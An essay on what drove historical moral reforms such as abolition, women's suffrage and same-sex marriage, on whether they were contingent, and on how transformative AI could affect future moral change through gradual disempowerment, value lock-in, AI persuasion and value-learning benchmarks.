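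In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) find Kumar and Campbell's evidence so weak that it should not change anyone's mind. Kumar and Campbell rely on experiments with the trolley problem, a thought experiment about killing one person to save five. In one experiment, people who first read about pushing a man to his death judged a less direct way of killing differently from people who read about the less direct way first, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Other explanations fit this result, and the change is very small compared with deciding that slavery is wrong. Small changes could add up if people reasoned about morality often and the effects lasted, but Rehren and Blunden know of no study that has measured either.

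Kumar and Campbell argue that people learned more about the groups they were mistreating and then reasoned their way to better views. Testing this against the historical evidence would require records showing that the same people learned the facts before they changed their views, and that no third cause, such as more schooling or prosperity, explains both. Nobody has such records for the eighteenth century. In psychologists' studies of how contact with another group reduces prejudice, knowledge seems to matter less than lower anxiety and greater empathy. Similarly, personal stories worked better than arguments in Kalla and Broockman's doorstep experiments.

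Rehren and Blunden criticise only the claim that reasoning changed large numbers of people directly. They set aside the possibility that it convinces a few, who then spread their view by other means. The history of abolition supports this possibility. In 1785 Thomas Clarkson, hoping to win a prize, entered a Cambridge essay competition on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. He won, but he could not stop thinking about what he had written, and he spent much of the rest of his life working for abolition. The public mostly saw his plan of the slave ship *Brookes* rather than reading his Latin essay.

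Good arguments can also make a practice harder to defend. Tam notes that the slave trade's British supporters mostly avoided questions of justice and talked about the national economy. This weakened their position once ministers decided the country could afford the ban. The lawyer who could not say how same-sex marriage would harm California's interest in procreation was in a similar position. But this pressure depends on the audience. American slaveholders, speaking mainly to one another, produced and believed elaborate moral defences of slavery.

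Campaigners seldom have to choose between argument and struggle. In *Making Space for Justice*, Moody-Adams describes a division of labour in which some people march or strike, others write criticism, and leaders come to represent the movement's values. Together they have to persuade the public that a situation is unjust, that a reasonable remedy exists and that people could bring it about. On this view, protest is partly a way of making an argument. But campaigners for Prohibition persuaded the public of all three, so a movement can succeed at persuasion and still be wrong.

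### Groups that cannot speak for themselves

Animals, small children and people not yet born have gained some protection even though they cannot resist, so something other than the resistance of the oppressed can correct the powerful. Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and two years later Wilberforce helped to found the society that became the RSPCA. The Parliament that freed Britain's slaves in 1833 also barred most textile mills from employing children under nine. A Welsh law of 2015 created a commissioner to look after the interests of future generations.

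Anderson could reply that people resisted on the animals' behalf, much as Tam points out that British campaigners did for slaves in Jamaica. But this reply gives up an important part of the theory. Animals cannot organise a boycott, so something other than their resistance must have moved the first people who campaigned for them, most likely sympathy and argument.

The protections are also weak where strong ones would be expensive. The 1822 law did not stop anyone from working or slaughtering cattle. Farmers now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, which the main American law on humane slaughter does not cover. Children have done better, but every adult was once a child and many have children of their own. This pattern fits a weaker version of Anderson's view, in which groups that cannot resist may get help, but usually late and mostly where it requires little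 sacrifice from others.

British abolition is an encouraging exception, since Britons made real sacrifices for people most of them would never meet. That is one reason the Sentience Institute studied it for lessons that might help the movement against animal farming. Its report recommends that campaigners focus on changing institutions. However, unlike farmed animals, enslaved people could revolt and write books, and Equiano could tell English audiences what a slave ship was like.

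Kitcher's method can include animals and future people more easily, because it requires only that somebody represent their perspectives. But it is hard to check whether the representative has those perspectives right. White abolitionists spoke for slaves and were wrong about what they would want to do once free, and the freed people corrected them. Animals can't correct the people who speak for them, and future people won't be able to until it is too late.

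### Which reading fits which change

Anderson's reading is most persuasive in Haiti and Brazil, where enslaved people themselves forced abolition. It partly fits Britain's abolition of slavery in 1833, because the Jamaican revolt and its suppression moved British opinion. It fits the American Civil War less well. The war broke the slaveholders' power, which Anderson thinks is necessary, but white southerners' conduct over much of the next century showed that it had done little to correct their beliefs.

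The 1807 ban is better evidence for the accounts of Tam and Appiah, and for the party bargaining that Kaufmann and Pape describe. These explanations are compatible, although Tam denies that political expediency explains the ban. Politicians could benefit from abolition because so many Britons had come to find the slave trade shameful.

Party interest explains much of the timing of women's suffrage in New Zealand, Britain and the United States. In Switzerland, where male voters decided, national pride may have first delayed the reform and later made the exclusion of women embarrassing. The cantons that let women vote early also resemble Anderson's experiments in living, but the men of Appenzell Innerrhoden watched a small experiment of this kind for twenty years and were not persuaded.

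The change in American opinion on same-sex marriage came closer to Kitcher's ideal than anything else in the record, because many people heard from someone they already cared about. But no institution arranged these conversations, and gay people had to start them, often at some risk.

None of these readings makes moral reasoning useless. Only a purely interest-based account does that, because it holds that people would have struck the same bargain without any moral argument. That account struggles to explain why Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade when slave traders bought their knives, or why Swiss men halved the weight of their own votes by giving women the vote. Both groups may have acted more from sympathy or pride than from logic, but somebody first had to convince them that a slave ship was an offence against British liberty, or that a country where only men could vote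 was hardly a democracy.

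## Would these changes have happened anyway?

Knowing what moved people to end slavery does not settle whether it would have ended without them. An outcome is contingent to the degree that different earlier events or choices would have changed it. The date of abolition could be contingent, since Parliament might have banned the slave trade in 1796 or in 1850. The antislavery movement could be contingent too, if it might easily never have formed. But even if both were contingent, slavery would still be legal today only if it had also survived every later movement, government and economic change that might have ended it.

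### One movement and one empire

MacAskill thinks slavery might have survived. In *What We Owe the Future* he argues that economic forces were not ending it. More Africans crossed the Atlantic as captives in the 1820s than in any other decade except the 1780s. When Britain freed its slaves, the price of sugar rose by about half, which cost the public £21 million over seven years, slightly more than the government paid the owners. Machines would not have made slaves useless soon either. They took over the cotton harvest in the American South only after the Second World War, and the ancient Greeks had used slaves as bankers, craftsmen and civil servants. Christopher Leslie Brown, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, adds that owners kept slaves for sex, status and domestic service. He knows of no case in the Americas in which slaveholders gave up slavery because it no longer paid.

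MacAskill also argues that abolition happened essentially once. People kept slaves in most parts of the world for thousands of years, but a lasting campaign to ban slavery began only in eighteenth-century Britain. The 80,000 Hours notes to the interview call this a big clue that opposition to slavery was contingent. France had its own critics of slavery, including Montesquieu and Condorcet, but Jacques Pierre Brissot founded the French abolitionist society after visiting London and meeting Thomas Clarkson. Several Chinese rulers tried to restrict or abolish slavery, but it revived under later dynasties until a final ban in 1909.

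Britain then used its navy and diplomacy to spread abolition, which still took more than a century. Ethiopia abolished slavery in 1942 and Saudi Arabia in 1962. Mauritania did so in 1980 but made owning people a crime only in 2007. MacAskill asks readers to be open to the idea that abolition was contingent, but does not claim to have proved it. He also sees merit in the rival view that the spread of liberal thought made abolition very likely.

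The argument from a single movement is weaker than it looks. Once the British campaign had succeeded and Britain was pressing other countries to follow, they had little chance to start separate movements, so we would see only one even if others had been on the way. The thousands of years without a movement are better evidence, but they are also consistent with the right conditions first appearing in the eighteenth century.

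Abolition also began in more than one place. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual emancipation in 1780, seven years before the London committee met, though Quakers were behind both. The slaves of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, freed themselves while British troops were trying to conquer the colony and preserve slavery there. Haiti is a clear exception to Brown's claim that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force.

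Brown's position is more guarded than this remark suggests, and he has described it in two ways that seem to conflict. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely", given what the world had been like in the eighteenth. In the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change* he said he was not claiming that abolition was "unlikely or highly contingent", only that it was not a natural part of becoming modern. The two statements are easier to reconcile if the unlikely part was the movement, as Brown says later in the 80,000 Hours interview. Nothing like the movement had existed before, and people could hardly have imagined it. Once it existed, some law against slavery or the slave trade became "far more likely", because each generation of campaigners could try again.

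Brown thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century without the abolitionist movement. He also doubts that the movement could have formed if Britain had kept its American colonies. Americans had rebelled over the Tea Act even though it lowered the duty on tea, so they would hardly have let London tell them how to treat their slaves. But he accepts that Massachusetts might have outlawed slavery on its own.

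The historian Wyman-McCarthy, in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, points out that Brown and MacAskill emphasise different kinds of luck, Brown the historical moment and MacAskill the choices of activists. Benjamin Lay, the Quaker whom MacAskill admires, had ample courage as an activist in the 1730s, but no national movement followed. Clarkson was lucky to be 25 when the British had just lost America and were wondering what was wrong with their empire. Brown thinks that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one.

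The date of emancipation was more obviously a matter of chance. MacAskill cites the historian Michael Taylor, who thinks the 1833 law could have taken decades longer to pass. The election after the Reform Act had just produced an unusually favourable Parliament, and two of the leading campaigners, Wilberforce and Zachary Macaulay, had died by 1838. Fowell Buxton, who led the campaign in Parliament, reportedly said in 1824 that he would be satisfied if slavery ended within seventy years.

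### Changes that began long before 1776

Eltis gives the American Revolution a much smaller role. He thinks the attitudes that made abolition possible had been changing for generations, and that slavery was only one of the things they affected. Europeans were slowly coming to see Africans as people they could not enslave, and they were also becoming less willing to tolerate cruelty. The last time the English burned a woman for murdering her husband was probably in 1737. In 1726 they executed a Bristol sea captain for killing a cabin boy, and a crowd jeered him on his way to the dock. Eltis found no prosecutions of captains for excessive force in records from the mid-seventeenth century.

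Captives helped bring the slave trade to public notice by revolting. Eltis has records of 579 revolts or attacks on slave ships and their boats. Nearly four in five took place between 1726 and 1800, when traders carried just under half of all captives. Some of this difference came from better reporting. The shipping newspaper Lloyd's List mentioned none of the five revolts known to have occurred on English ships between 1702 and 1704, but by 1742 it reported them often. Eltis thinks the reporting itself mattered, because readers learned about the trade's violence from newspapers for sixty years before anyone asked them to petition against it. He thinks abolition would not have happened without slave resistance, or at least not when it did.

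Those newspaper stories had no antislavery message for decades, so they show that readers were interested, not that they disapproved. Brown also asks whether growing discomfort with cruelty produced the antislavery movement or resulted from it. The navy's turn against flogging, for example, came partly from the campaign against whipping slaves. But much of Eltis's evidence is too early to be explained that way. Before there was a national campaign against the Atlantic trade, the East India Company had restricted slave trading in India (1774) and Parliament had begun to free Scottish coal miners, whom the law had bound to their mines for life (1775).

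The Netherlands is harder for Eltis to explain. It was rich, commercial and literate, yet it abolished the slave trade and slavery with little pressure from its own public. Brown says that British pressure forced the Dutch to act. Eltis wonders whether Dutch traders had less to do with Africans, because, unlike the British and French, they never named ships after individual African rulers. But if the general trends he describes produced a movement in Britain and none in the Netherlands, something more particular to Britain must have mattered too.

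Industrialisation is the other obvious force that might have ended slavery eventually. Eltis gives it a limited role, mainly through faster travel and communication, which made people more aware of distant suffering. Figueroa and Fouka's evidence on industrialists in Parliament supports a larger role. Brown rejects the idea that industry made slavery unprofitable, but he accepts that the growth of abolitionism and industry in the same country at the same time is striking, and thinks historians should re-examine the connection.

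According to MacAskill, Eltis also thinks that once people accepted equal rights and freedom from coercion, consistency was bound to count against slavery. MacAskill replies that societies can live with inconsistency for a very long time. In 1901 Mississippi began building Parchman Farm, a prison where convicts, mostly black, worked cotton fields under threat of whipping. The state ended the worst practices there only in the 1970s, when courts forced it to. The Thirteenth Amendment allows forced labour as a punishment for crime, and many American prisoners still work for about a dollar an hour or nothing.

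On this evidence, the date of abolition depended heavily on luck, and the movement did too, to a lesser degree. It is much less certain that the final outcome did. Without Clarkson's campaign, there would still have been slave revolts, newspapers and factories, and another two centuries for a different campaign to emerge.

### Votes and marriage spread faster

Women's suffrage spread to most countries within about sixty years of New Zealand's law of 1893. The Netherlands introduced same-sex marriage in 2001, and by 2025 38 countries had it. If a reform succeeds in dozens of places under different parties and constitutions, no single accident can explain it. New Zealand's suffrage law passed because two angry councillors voted for it, but women there would surely have the vote today even if both men had voted against it.

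A reform can succeed quickly in many places and still come from one source. The spread of a reform by example, pressure or force is called diffusion. The Women's Christian Temperance Union had come to New Zealand from the United States, and from 1904 suffragists shared advice and speakers through an international alliance. In more than a quarter of the countries Teele counted, a colonial power or a conqueror imposed women's suffrage. Australians voted on same-sex marriage after watching Ireland and the United States adopt it.

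The example of other countries was not enough on its own, though. Swiss men could see women voting in Germany and Austria from 1919, but they refused Swiss women the vote for another half century. Same-sex marriage has also spread very unevenly. Most of the 38 countries that allow it are in Europe or the Americas, while Uganda passed a law in 2023 that allows the death penalty for some homosexual acts.

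The three reforms also influenced one another. Brown told 80,000 Hours that the nineteenth-century women's rights movement came directly out of the campaign against slavery, and that the American civil rights movement made gay rights more likely. He expects women would have moved towards equality anyway, but the suffragists learned a great deal from abolitionists. If the antislavery movement was a lucky accident, some of what followed may have been lucky too. The three successes are therefore not independent evidence that societies tend to improve.

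### Does agreement point to moral truth?

Huemer believes that these changes are evidence of moral truth. Sceptics say that emotion, culture and evolution produce our moral beliefs, and that none of these would lead us to moral truth even if it existed. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer replies that they cannot explain why so many societies have moved in the same direction, towards liberalism. By this he means recognising people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of the individual and opposing needless violence and coercion. Almost every past society rejected at least some of these values. Besides the decline of slavery, torture and war, Huemer cites the spread of democracy and the fall in Europe's murder rate from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3.

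Genes change far too slowly to explain why Americans turned against racial segregation within a few decades. Culture can explain why a child in Ohio grows up thinking slavery is wrong, but Huemer thinks it cannot explain why cultures that once differed greatly came to agree. He proposes that people have some ability to see moral truths by intuition, much as they see mathematical truths, but that bias and custom usually interfere. In his account, bias and custom affect reformers less than other people. Others gradually come to see what the reformers saw, and over centuries opinion approaches the truth.

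Huemer relies heavily on how well the changes fit together. Opposition to slavery, torture and male-only voting all follow from equal respect for persons, and he finds it hard to believe that separate social forces produced all three by coincidence. He contrasts them with "schliberalism", an ideology he invented by combining the unrelated views that fetuses have rights, that pleasure is good and that breaking promises is permissible.

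In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster (2019) accepts that there is a trend but thinks it is less solid than Huemer does. He thinks it is partly a product of selection and a Western point of view. He denies that the trend is a coincidence, and argues that the changes affected one another, as they would if abolitionists taught suffragists how to campaign. Societies also came to share technology and ways of making a living, learned from the same disasters, and needed rules that let strangers cooperate across the world. People also noticed inconsistencies in their own views. Hopster thinks these causes together explain the trend better than moral facts do.

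*Testing Moral Progress*, another reply, published on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, argues that rising wealth fits the history better than moral learning does. It also distinguishes change from convergence, since societies can all move in one direction without getting any closer together. However, wealth does not easily explain the timing of abolition. Brown points out that the wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery.

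Diffusion is a more serious problem for Huemer. When two students give the same answer, their agreement is some reason to trust it if they worked separately, but adds very little if one copied the other. Brazil ended its slave trade in 1850 with British warships in its harbours, so its decision is no evidence that Brazilians had seen a moral truth. If the strongest navy of the nineteenth century had belonged to a state that believed in slavery, other countries might have converged on slavery instead.

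Huemer could answer that people choose what to copy. Countries copied vaccination because it worked, and perhaps they copied women's suffrage because they saw that it was fair. This reply is reasonable where a society had a real choice, as Irish voters did in 2015, but it does not apply where a stronger country used force. A sceptic could also still say that people copy whatever rich and powerful countries do.

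### Thirty successes or one?

A rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised shows how much depends on copying. Suppose that something has an unknown chance of success, and that before seeing any trials we consider every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. After watching some trials, the probability we should give to success next time is

(successes + 1) / (trials + 2).

With no trials, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/2. If thirty countries abolished slavery independently, the probability that another society, developing separately, would also abolish it is 31/32, or about 97 per cent. But if one country abolished slavery and the other 29 copied that country, there has been only one trial, and the probability is 2/3.

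The truth presumably lies somewhere in between, because most countries had campaigners of their own as well as foreign examples. Statisticians often allow for this with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if the cases are independent and 1 if they are all copies. Thirty cases are then worth about

30 / (1 + 29*r*)

independent ones. If *r* is 0.1, thirty countries count as fewer than eight, and putting that number into Laplace's rule gives about 90 per cent. If *r* is 0.5, they count as about two, and the answer falls to 75 per cent. Nobody has measured *r* for abolition.

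It is also unclear what should count as a trial. The calculation so far has included only successes. One could instead count each large slaveholding civilisation in history as a trial, and as a failure if it never produced a movement against slavery. If only one of twenty succeeded, the rule would give 2/22, or 9 per cent. That is too pessimistic, because the rule assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, and ancient Rome had no printing press and no petitions to Parliament. The rule also starts from the arbitrary assumption that all chances of success are equally likely. It therefore cannot establish how likely abolition was, but it does show that a long list of countries may provide little more evidence than the first country alone.

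### Reversals

If a reform would have happened sooner or later anyway, we would expect it to be hard to undo, or at least to return after a defeat. Napoleon restored slavery in the French colonies, and France did not abolish it again until 1848. There are larger test cases in the twentieth century.

According to MacAskill, Nazi Germany used about eleven million forced labourers during the Second World War, three-quarters of them civilians. At the peak, forced labourers made up about a quarter of the workforce. He puts the Soviet number at six million in 1946, or 8 per cent of the working population. Both were industrial states with educated populations, and neither lacked machines. They still found forced labour useful, as one would expect from Brown's doubts about mechanisation.

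Neither Nazi Germany nor the Soviet Union openly brought back the buying and selling of people. Eltis sees this as a sign of how far attitudes had moved. He writes that guards and prisoners alike understood the irony of the slogan "work sets you free" at Nazi camps, whereas the crews of slave ships called *Liberty* had seen nothing odd in the name. If he is right, the change in values survived to the extent that the authorities felt a need to lie, but this did not help the prisoners. German forced labour ended because Germany lost the war. The Soviet camps shrank after Stalin died in 1953 and his successors released most of the prisoners. A public campaign did not end forced labour in either country, because the government would have arrested the campaigners.

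Some people have since defended slavery openly. The Islamic State, which seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, enslaved thousands of women and girls from the Yazidi religious minority and published a justification in its magazine. It lost its territory within five years, again through military defeat.

The exclusion of Afghan women has lasted longer. Afghan women first voted in the 1960s, and after 2001 they sat in parliament, taught in universities and worked as judges. The Taliban retook the country in August 2021 and soon closed secondary schools to girls. In December 2022 they barred women from universities and from most work for aid organisations. They have held no elections, so men have lost the vote too, but the bans on secondary and university study apply only to girls and women.

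The earlier reforms may have collapsed because the foreign armies that had kept them in place left. But a reform imposed by outsiders can last if people at home come to value it and have the means to defend it. Japanese women, for example, first voted in a national election in 1946, under American occupation, and kept the vote after the occupation ended in 1952.

In national surveys before 2021, large majorities of Afghans said that girls should go to school. The Taliban did not need to persuade them otherwise, because they had won the war. When women marched in Kabul in September 2021, Taliban fighters beat some of them and fired into the air to break up the crowd.

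## What carries over to a world with transformative AI

A government that could send machines to enforce its orders would not depend on anyone's willingness to obey. The Taliban needed men to break up the women's march in Kabul, and men sometimes refuse such orders. In the 1880s Brazil's army asked not to hunt runaway slaves, and slavery there collapsed soon afterwards.

Past reforms relied on several conditions that nobody had arranged. The people harmed by a practice, or their allies, could often withhold something the powerful needed. Opponents of reform grew old and died. One state or canton could try a change while its neighbours watched. Campaigners had decades to make their case, and nobody on either side was vastly better at arguing than everybody else. Transformative AI could weaken all of these conditions, though it could also remove some obstacles that slowed past reforms. History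 gives some idea of how much each condition mattered, but claims about how AI will affect them are still largely conjecture.

### Being needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because governments and companies cannot function without them. Payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending, funded mostly by work, accounts for about 70 per cent of GDP. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. People easily overlook how much being needed protects them because they have never lived without that protection.

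AI could end this dependence without anyone seizing power. Companies would replace workers because their competitors were doing so. Taxes would come increasingly from the profits of AI, so a government would lose less by neglecting its citizens. Strikers would have little to bargain with, and surveillance could stop a revolt before it started. Citizens might ask the state to share the new wealth, but they would then rely for their income on a state that no longer relied on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil, which can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich without asking much of anyone else.

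The history of abolition supports part of this argument. The Jamaican strike of 1831 and the walkouts in São Paulo hurt the planters because nobody else was available to bring in the crop. Women's work in the First World War gave Asquith a reason to change sides on women's suffrage.

But being needed did not protect enslaved people. Cotton planters went to war to keep their slaves because they depended on them completely. An economy that could do without human labour would remove one of the main motives for forcing people to work, but it would also deprive strikers of their most effective way to apply pressure, which is to withhold their labour. Other motives for slavery would remain, since owners also kept slaves for sex and status.

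Not every reform required the people who suffered to have such leverage. Gay Americans could not have stopped the economy, and slaves in Jamaica could not vote in Britain. But both had sympathisers whose support politicians wanted. The greater danger in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is therefore that citizens in general would lose the power to help anybody. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to advise them and to draft and carry out the laws.

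Nobody can say how likely this is. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive when a government gains another source of wealth. But Norwegians still staff the army and the ministries. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that both assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. If progress stalled for a while, people who still had jobs and votes might notice the early damage and act. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would act in time, because any country or company that kept people in charge would risk falling behind its rivals.

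### Rulers and laws that never die

Stalin's death in 1953 helped Soviet prisoners more than any argument had. Ordinary opponents of reform also die, which probably matters most on subjects where adults seldom change their minds. If people lived much longer, or if AI systems with fixed values did jobs that people now hand on to successors, less change would happen this way.

*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers the extreme case of value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes fixed for a very long time and nobody can correct it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.) Past rulers failed to lock in their values because they died, their successors had other ideas, their officials served themselves, and later generations read the founding documents differently.

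AI might remove all of these obstacles. The founders of an institution could store copies of AI systems that understood their wishes in detail, and the institution would consult these copies when new questions came up. It could also compare the AI systems it used every day with the stored copies, and replace any whose values had changed.

Keeping the originals safe would be the easy part. Suppose the institution had ten copies in different places, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of destruction in a year, and it replaced any it lost. The chance of losing all ten in the same year would be

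(1/1,000)¹⁰ = 1/10³⁰.

In practice the risks would not be independent, because one war could destroy every copy. But an institution with no rivals left would face less risk from war. Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue the same values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

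This claim about what AGI would make possible assumes that engineers can make AI reliably loyal to a stated set of goals. People who worry about AI safety want that ability too, so success in making AI safe could also make lock-in easier. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that people alive this century will be able to predictably influence the value of the far future.

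Earlier attempts to bind the future were much weaker than those an AI-based institution might make possible. The Civil War stopped the proposed 1861 amendment to protect slavery, and federal judges struck down many state bans on same-sex marriage by interpreting the Fourteenth Amendment in a new way. The founders of an AI-based institution could try to prevent both military defeat and the reinterpretation of their rules.

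Locking in a society's values would be dangerous even if it were well meant. In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a 2026 post by Wei Dai, one participant suggested using the values of humanity in 2026 to limit how far society may change, to protect against future fanaticism. The participant then noticed that if earlier civilisations had done the same, they would probably have kept wives obedient to their husbands.

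### Hanson's two criticisms

Wyoming and New Zealand let women vote while most of the world still refused, and people elsewhere could see that little harm came of it. Trials like these need places that are free to do things differently. If one company, country or world government controlled the most powerful AI, it might not allow such trials.

Robin Hanson thinks a long reflection would have the same fault, because only a world government could hold back change for centuries. Toby Ord, in a comment on Wei Dai's post, calls this an argument against a straw man. He says neither he nor MacAskill proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or settling the galaxy, until people had found a safe way to take them or shown that the risk was unavoidable. That is a much narrower restriction, but somebody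 would still have to stop every country and company from building superintelligence. Hanson's worry about who would hold that power therefore remains.

Hanson's other criticism concerns moral changes that have already happened. In his Quillette essay *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), he argues that cultures used to be numerous and poor, and that those with damaging norms tended to shrink or disappear through famine, disease and war. In the last few centuries, many small cultures have merged into a few large ones, and peace and wealth have let societies survive with norms that would once have ruined them. Meanwhile, activists have changed norms faster than before. Hanson concludes that values now drift with little selection to correct them. His main evidence is falling birth rates, and he expects insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, to eventually replace the societies around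 them.

If Hanson is right, we can learn little from reformers' victories about whether their values will serve a society well in the long run. But survival is a poor test of whether a practice wrongs anyone. Slavery survived for thousands of years, and societies that captured their neighbours often did better than the neighbours. Abolition was an improvement because enslaved people wanted it and it ended a grave harm to them, even if selection did not favour it. Hanson's criticism is more troubling as a warning about the future, because if values change regardless of the consequences, they could as easily get worse as better.

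Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument that harmful ideologies have always needed living followers, which limited how much damage they could do before destroying themselves. If AI systems could create and spread ideas without people, they argue, an ideology could survive even after ruining its followers.

### Less time, and stronger persuaders

Britain's abolition campaign took 51 years, from the first meeting of the London committee in 1787 to the end of apprenticeship in 1838. If AI packed a century of technological change into each decade, a campaign of that length would last through about five centuries' worth of change. Many of the choices its supporters hoped to influence might be irreversible before it succeeded.

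Slow correction of moral errors allowed serious harm in the past, as the long history of forced sterilisation shows. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to speed up the spread of harmful ideas, leaving societies less time to learn to resist them. Campaigns might speed up too, but the personal experiences that can change people's views, such as getting to know a gay colleague or raising a daughter, would still take as long as before.

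AI is already good at persuasion, which is one part of campaigning. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated how far they agreed with a position on British policy, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. AI moved opinion about 8 points further on a 100-point scale than ordinary members of the public did. It also beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by nearly 5 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. Of the people who first opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

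AI won by producing more information. It wrote nearly 300 words a message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims in a conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims. People could also barely tell which persuaders were making things up. If quantity matters more than accuracy, the side with the better case has less of an advantage, and there is less reason to expect good values to win because the arguments for them are better.

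Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would add up to a larger effect. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers about policy, whereas many Americans changed their minds about same-sex marriage with the help of relatives and friends. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI may have no advantage over someone people already trust.

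The companies that build AI could gain the most influence, because they decide which positions their systems will argue for. The West India merchants had money and friends in Parliament but no such control over printers, so they could not stop those in Manchester from working for the abolitionists.

### How AI could help reformers

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap, skilled persuasion might also let small charities and local activists compete with richer rivals. As a modest example, their fourth experiment gave people a £1 bonus and invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a conversation about something else, while professional fundraisers from a firm that used to collect for the charity raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect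 was detectable.

Cheap expert advice from AI might do more for people whom institutions ignore. An independent AI adviser could have told Carrie Buck what her disloyal lawyer had failed to argue, and found someone to challenge the claim that her baby was "not quite normal". With similar help, the Swedes who complained to the medical board about their sterilisations might have found one another before a journalist found them. This is speculation, and in both cases somebody in authority would still have had to listen.

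AI might also inform the public better, but only if its claims were accurate. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, some systems were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate.

It is harder to see how AI could speak for animals or future people. An AI system could argue for chickens at every hearing on farming without getting tired or needing to be re-elected. But if it had learned about chickens mainly from human writing, it would repeat what people already believed about them, and the chickens could not correct it.

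AI might shorten the delay between a good argument and its adoption, depending on what causes the delay. More arguments like Samuel Sewall's would probably not have ended the slave trade much sooner, since the delay after 1792 had more to do with war and party politics. AI could help more where people do not know the facts or how many others privately agree with them.

The best hope may be that AI makes it cheaper to do the right thing. One participant in the discussion of Wei Dai's post thinks people today look more moral than their ancestors mainly because machines and paid servants have made slaves unnecessary. The participant cites people's treatment of animals as evidence of how little they have really changed. This view underrates the abolitionists, who won when slavery was still profitable. But legal protection for animals is weakest where it would cost the most, so a cheap meat substitute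 that tasted as good as meat might save more animals than a better argument would.

### Teaching a machine nine centuries of moral change

Some researchers hope that AI could learn how values improve and then help improve them. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worry that AI systems trained on today's opinions will reinforce those opinions, including ones that later generations would find abhorrent. They collected 38 gigabytes of text, written between 1221 and 2022, and used it to train two versions of Meta's Llama 3 language model for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. Each of the 18 models stands in for the people of its time.

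To compare the models' values, the researchers asked them 5,104 questions and reduced the answers to 19 numbers, such as how much weight a model gives to fairness. They then set three tasks for an AI system that learns from each century's model in turn. The tasks were to keep up with changing values, to predict later ones, and to influence the model that represents people while learning from it, as chatbots and their users may influence each other.

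The researchers tried two approaches. One simply retrained the AI system on each century's preferences. The other projected the trend, in one version by assuming that

next century = 2 × this century − last century.

The researchers recorded a preference between two answers as 1 or −1. If people preferred the same answer in both centuries, the formula gives 1. If they switched to it in the later century, the formula gives 2 × 1 − (−1) = 3, so a recent change of mind counts three times as much as a settled opinion.

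Neither approach was clearly better, and Qiu and colleagues call the results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive". They also found that their models reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent. Almost all the documents were in English, and enslaved people and women wrote few of those that survive from earlier centuries.

A deeper problem is that two of ProgressGym's tasks reward closeness to the values of later centuries, which treats whatever came next as progress. ProgressGym says it deliberately makes no assumption about the direction of progress, but this means its scores measure change, whether or not it was an improvement. An AI system that had projected American opinion forward from 1907 to 1937 in this way would have endorsed forced sterilisation. ProgressGym could not detect that mistake, because it uses a single model for the whole twentieth century, which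 includes both the rise of eugenics and its disgrace.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu and other colleagues returned to how chatbots and their users influence each other. Models learn beliefs from people's writing and repeat them to users, whose writing then helps train later models. The researchers simulated this loop and examined records of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. The diversity of what people discussed fell suddenly after OpenAI released new versions, and it stayed lower. This fits the hypothesis, but the people using the service, or their reasons for using it, may also have changed. A narrower range of conversation is also not the same as a permanent loss of moral disagreement. If the effect is real, though, people in many countries could come to hold more similar beliefs without any government forcing them to.

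### Would people come to agree on good values?

Wei Dai wrote *The Long (Self-)Correction* because he thinks humans are too flawed to build superintelligence safely, or even to oversee it. They are bad at philosophy and overconfident about it, easy to manipulate, and care a lot about status. His main hope is that people have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress on such problems over a very long time. He wants to preserve the conditions in which they did so and keep anyone from gaining the power to end the process.

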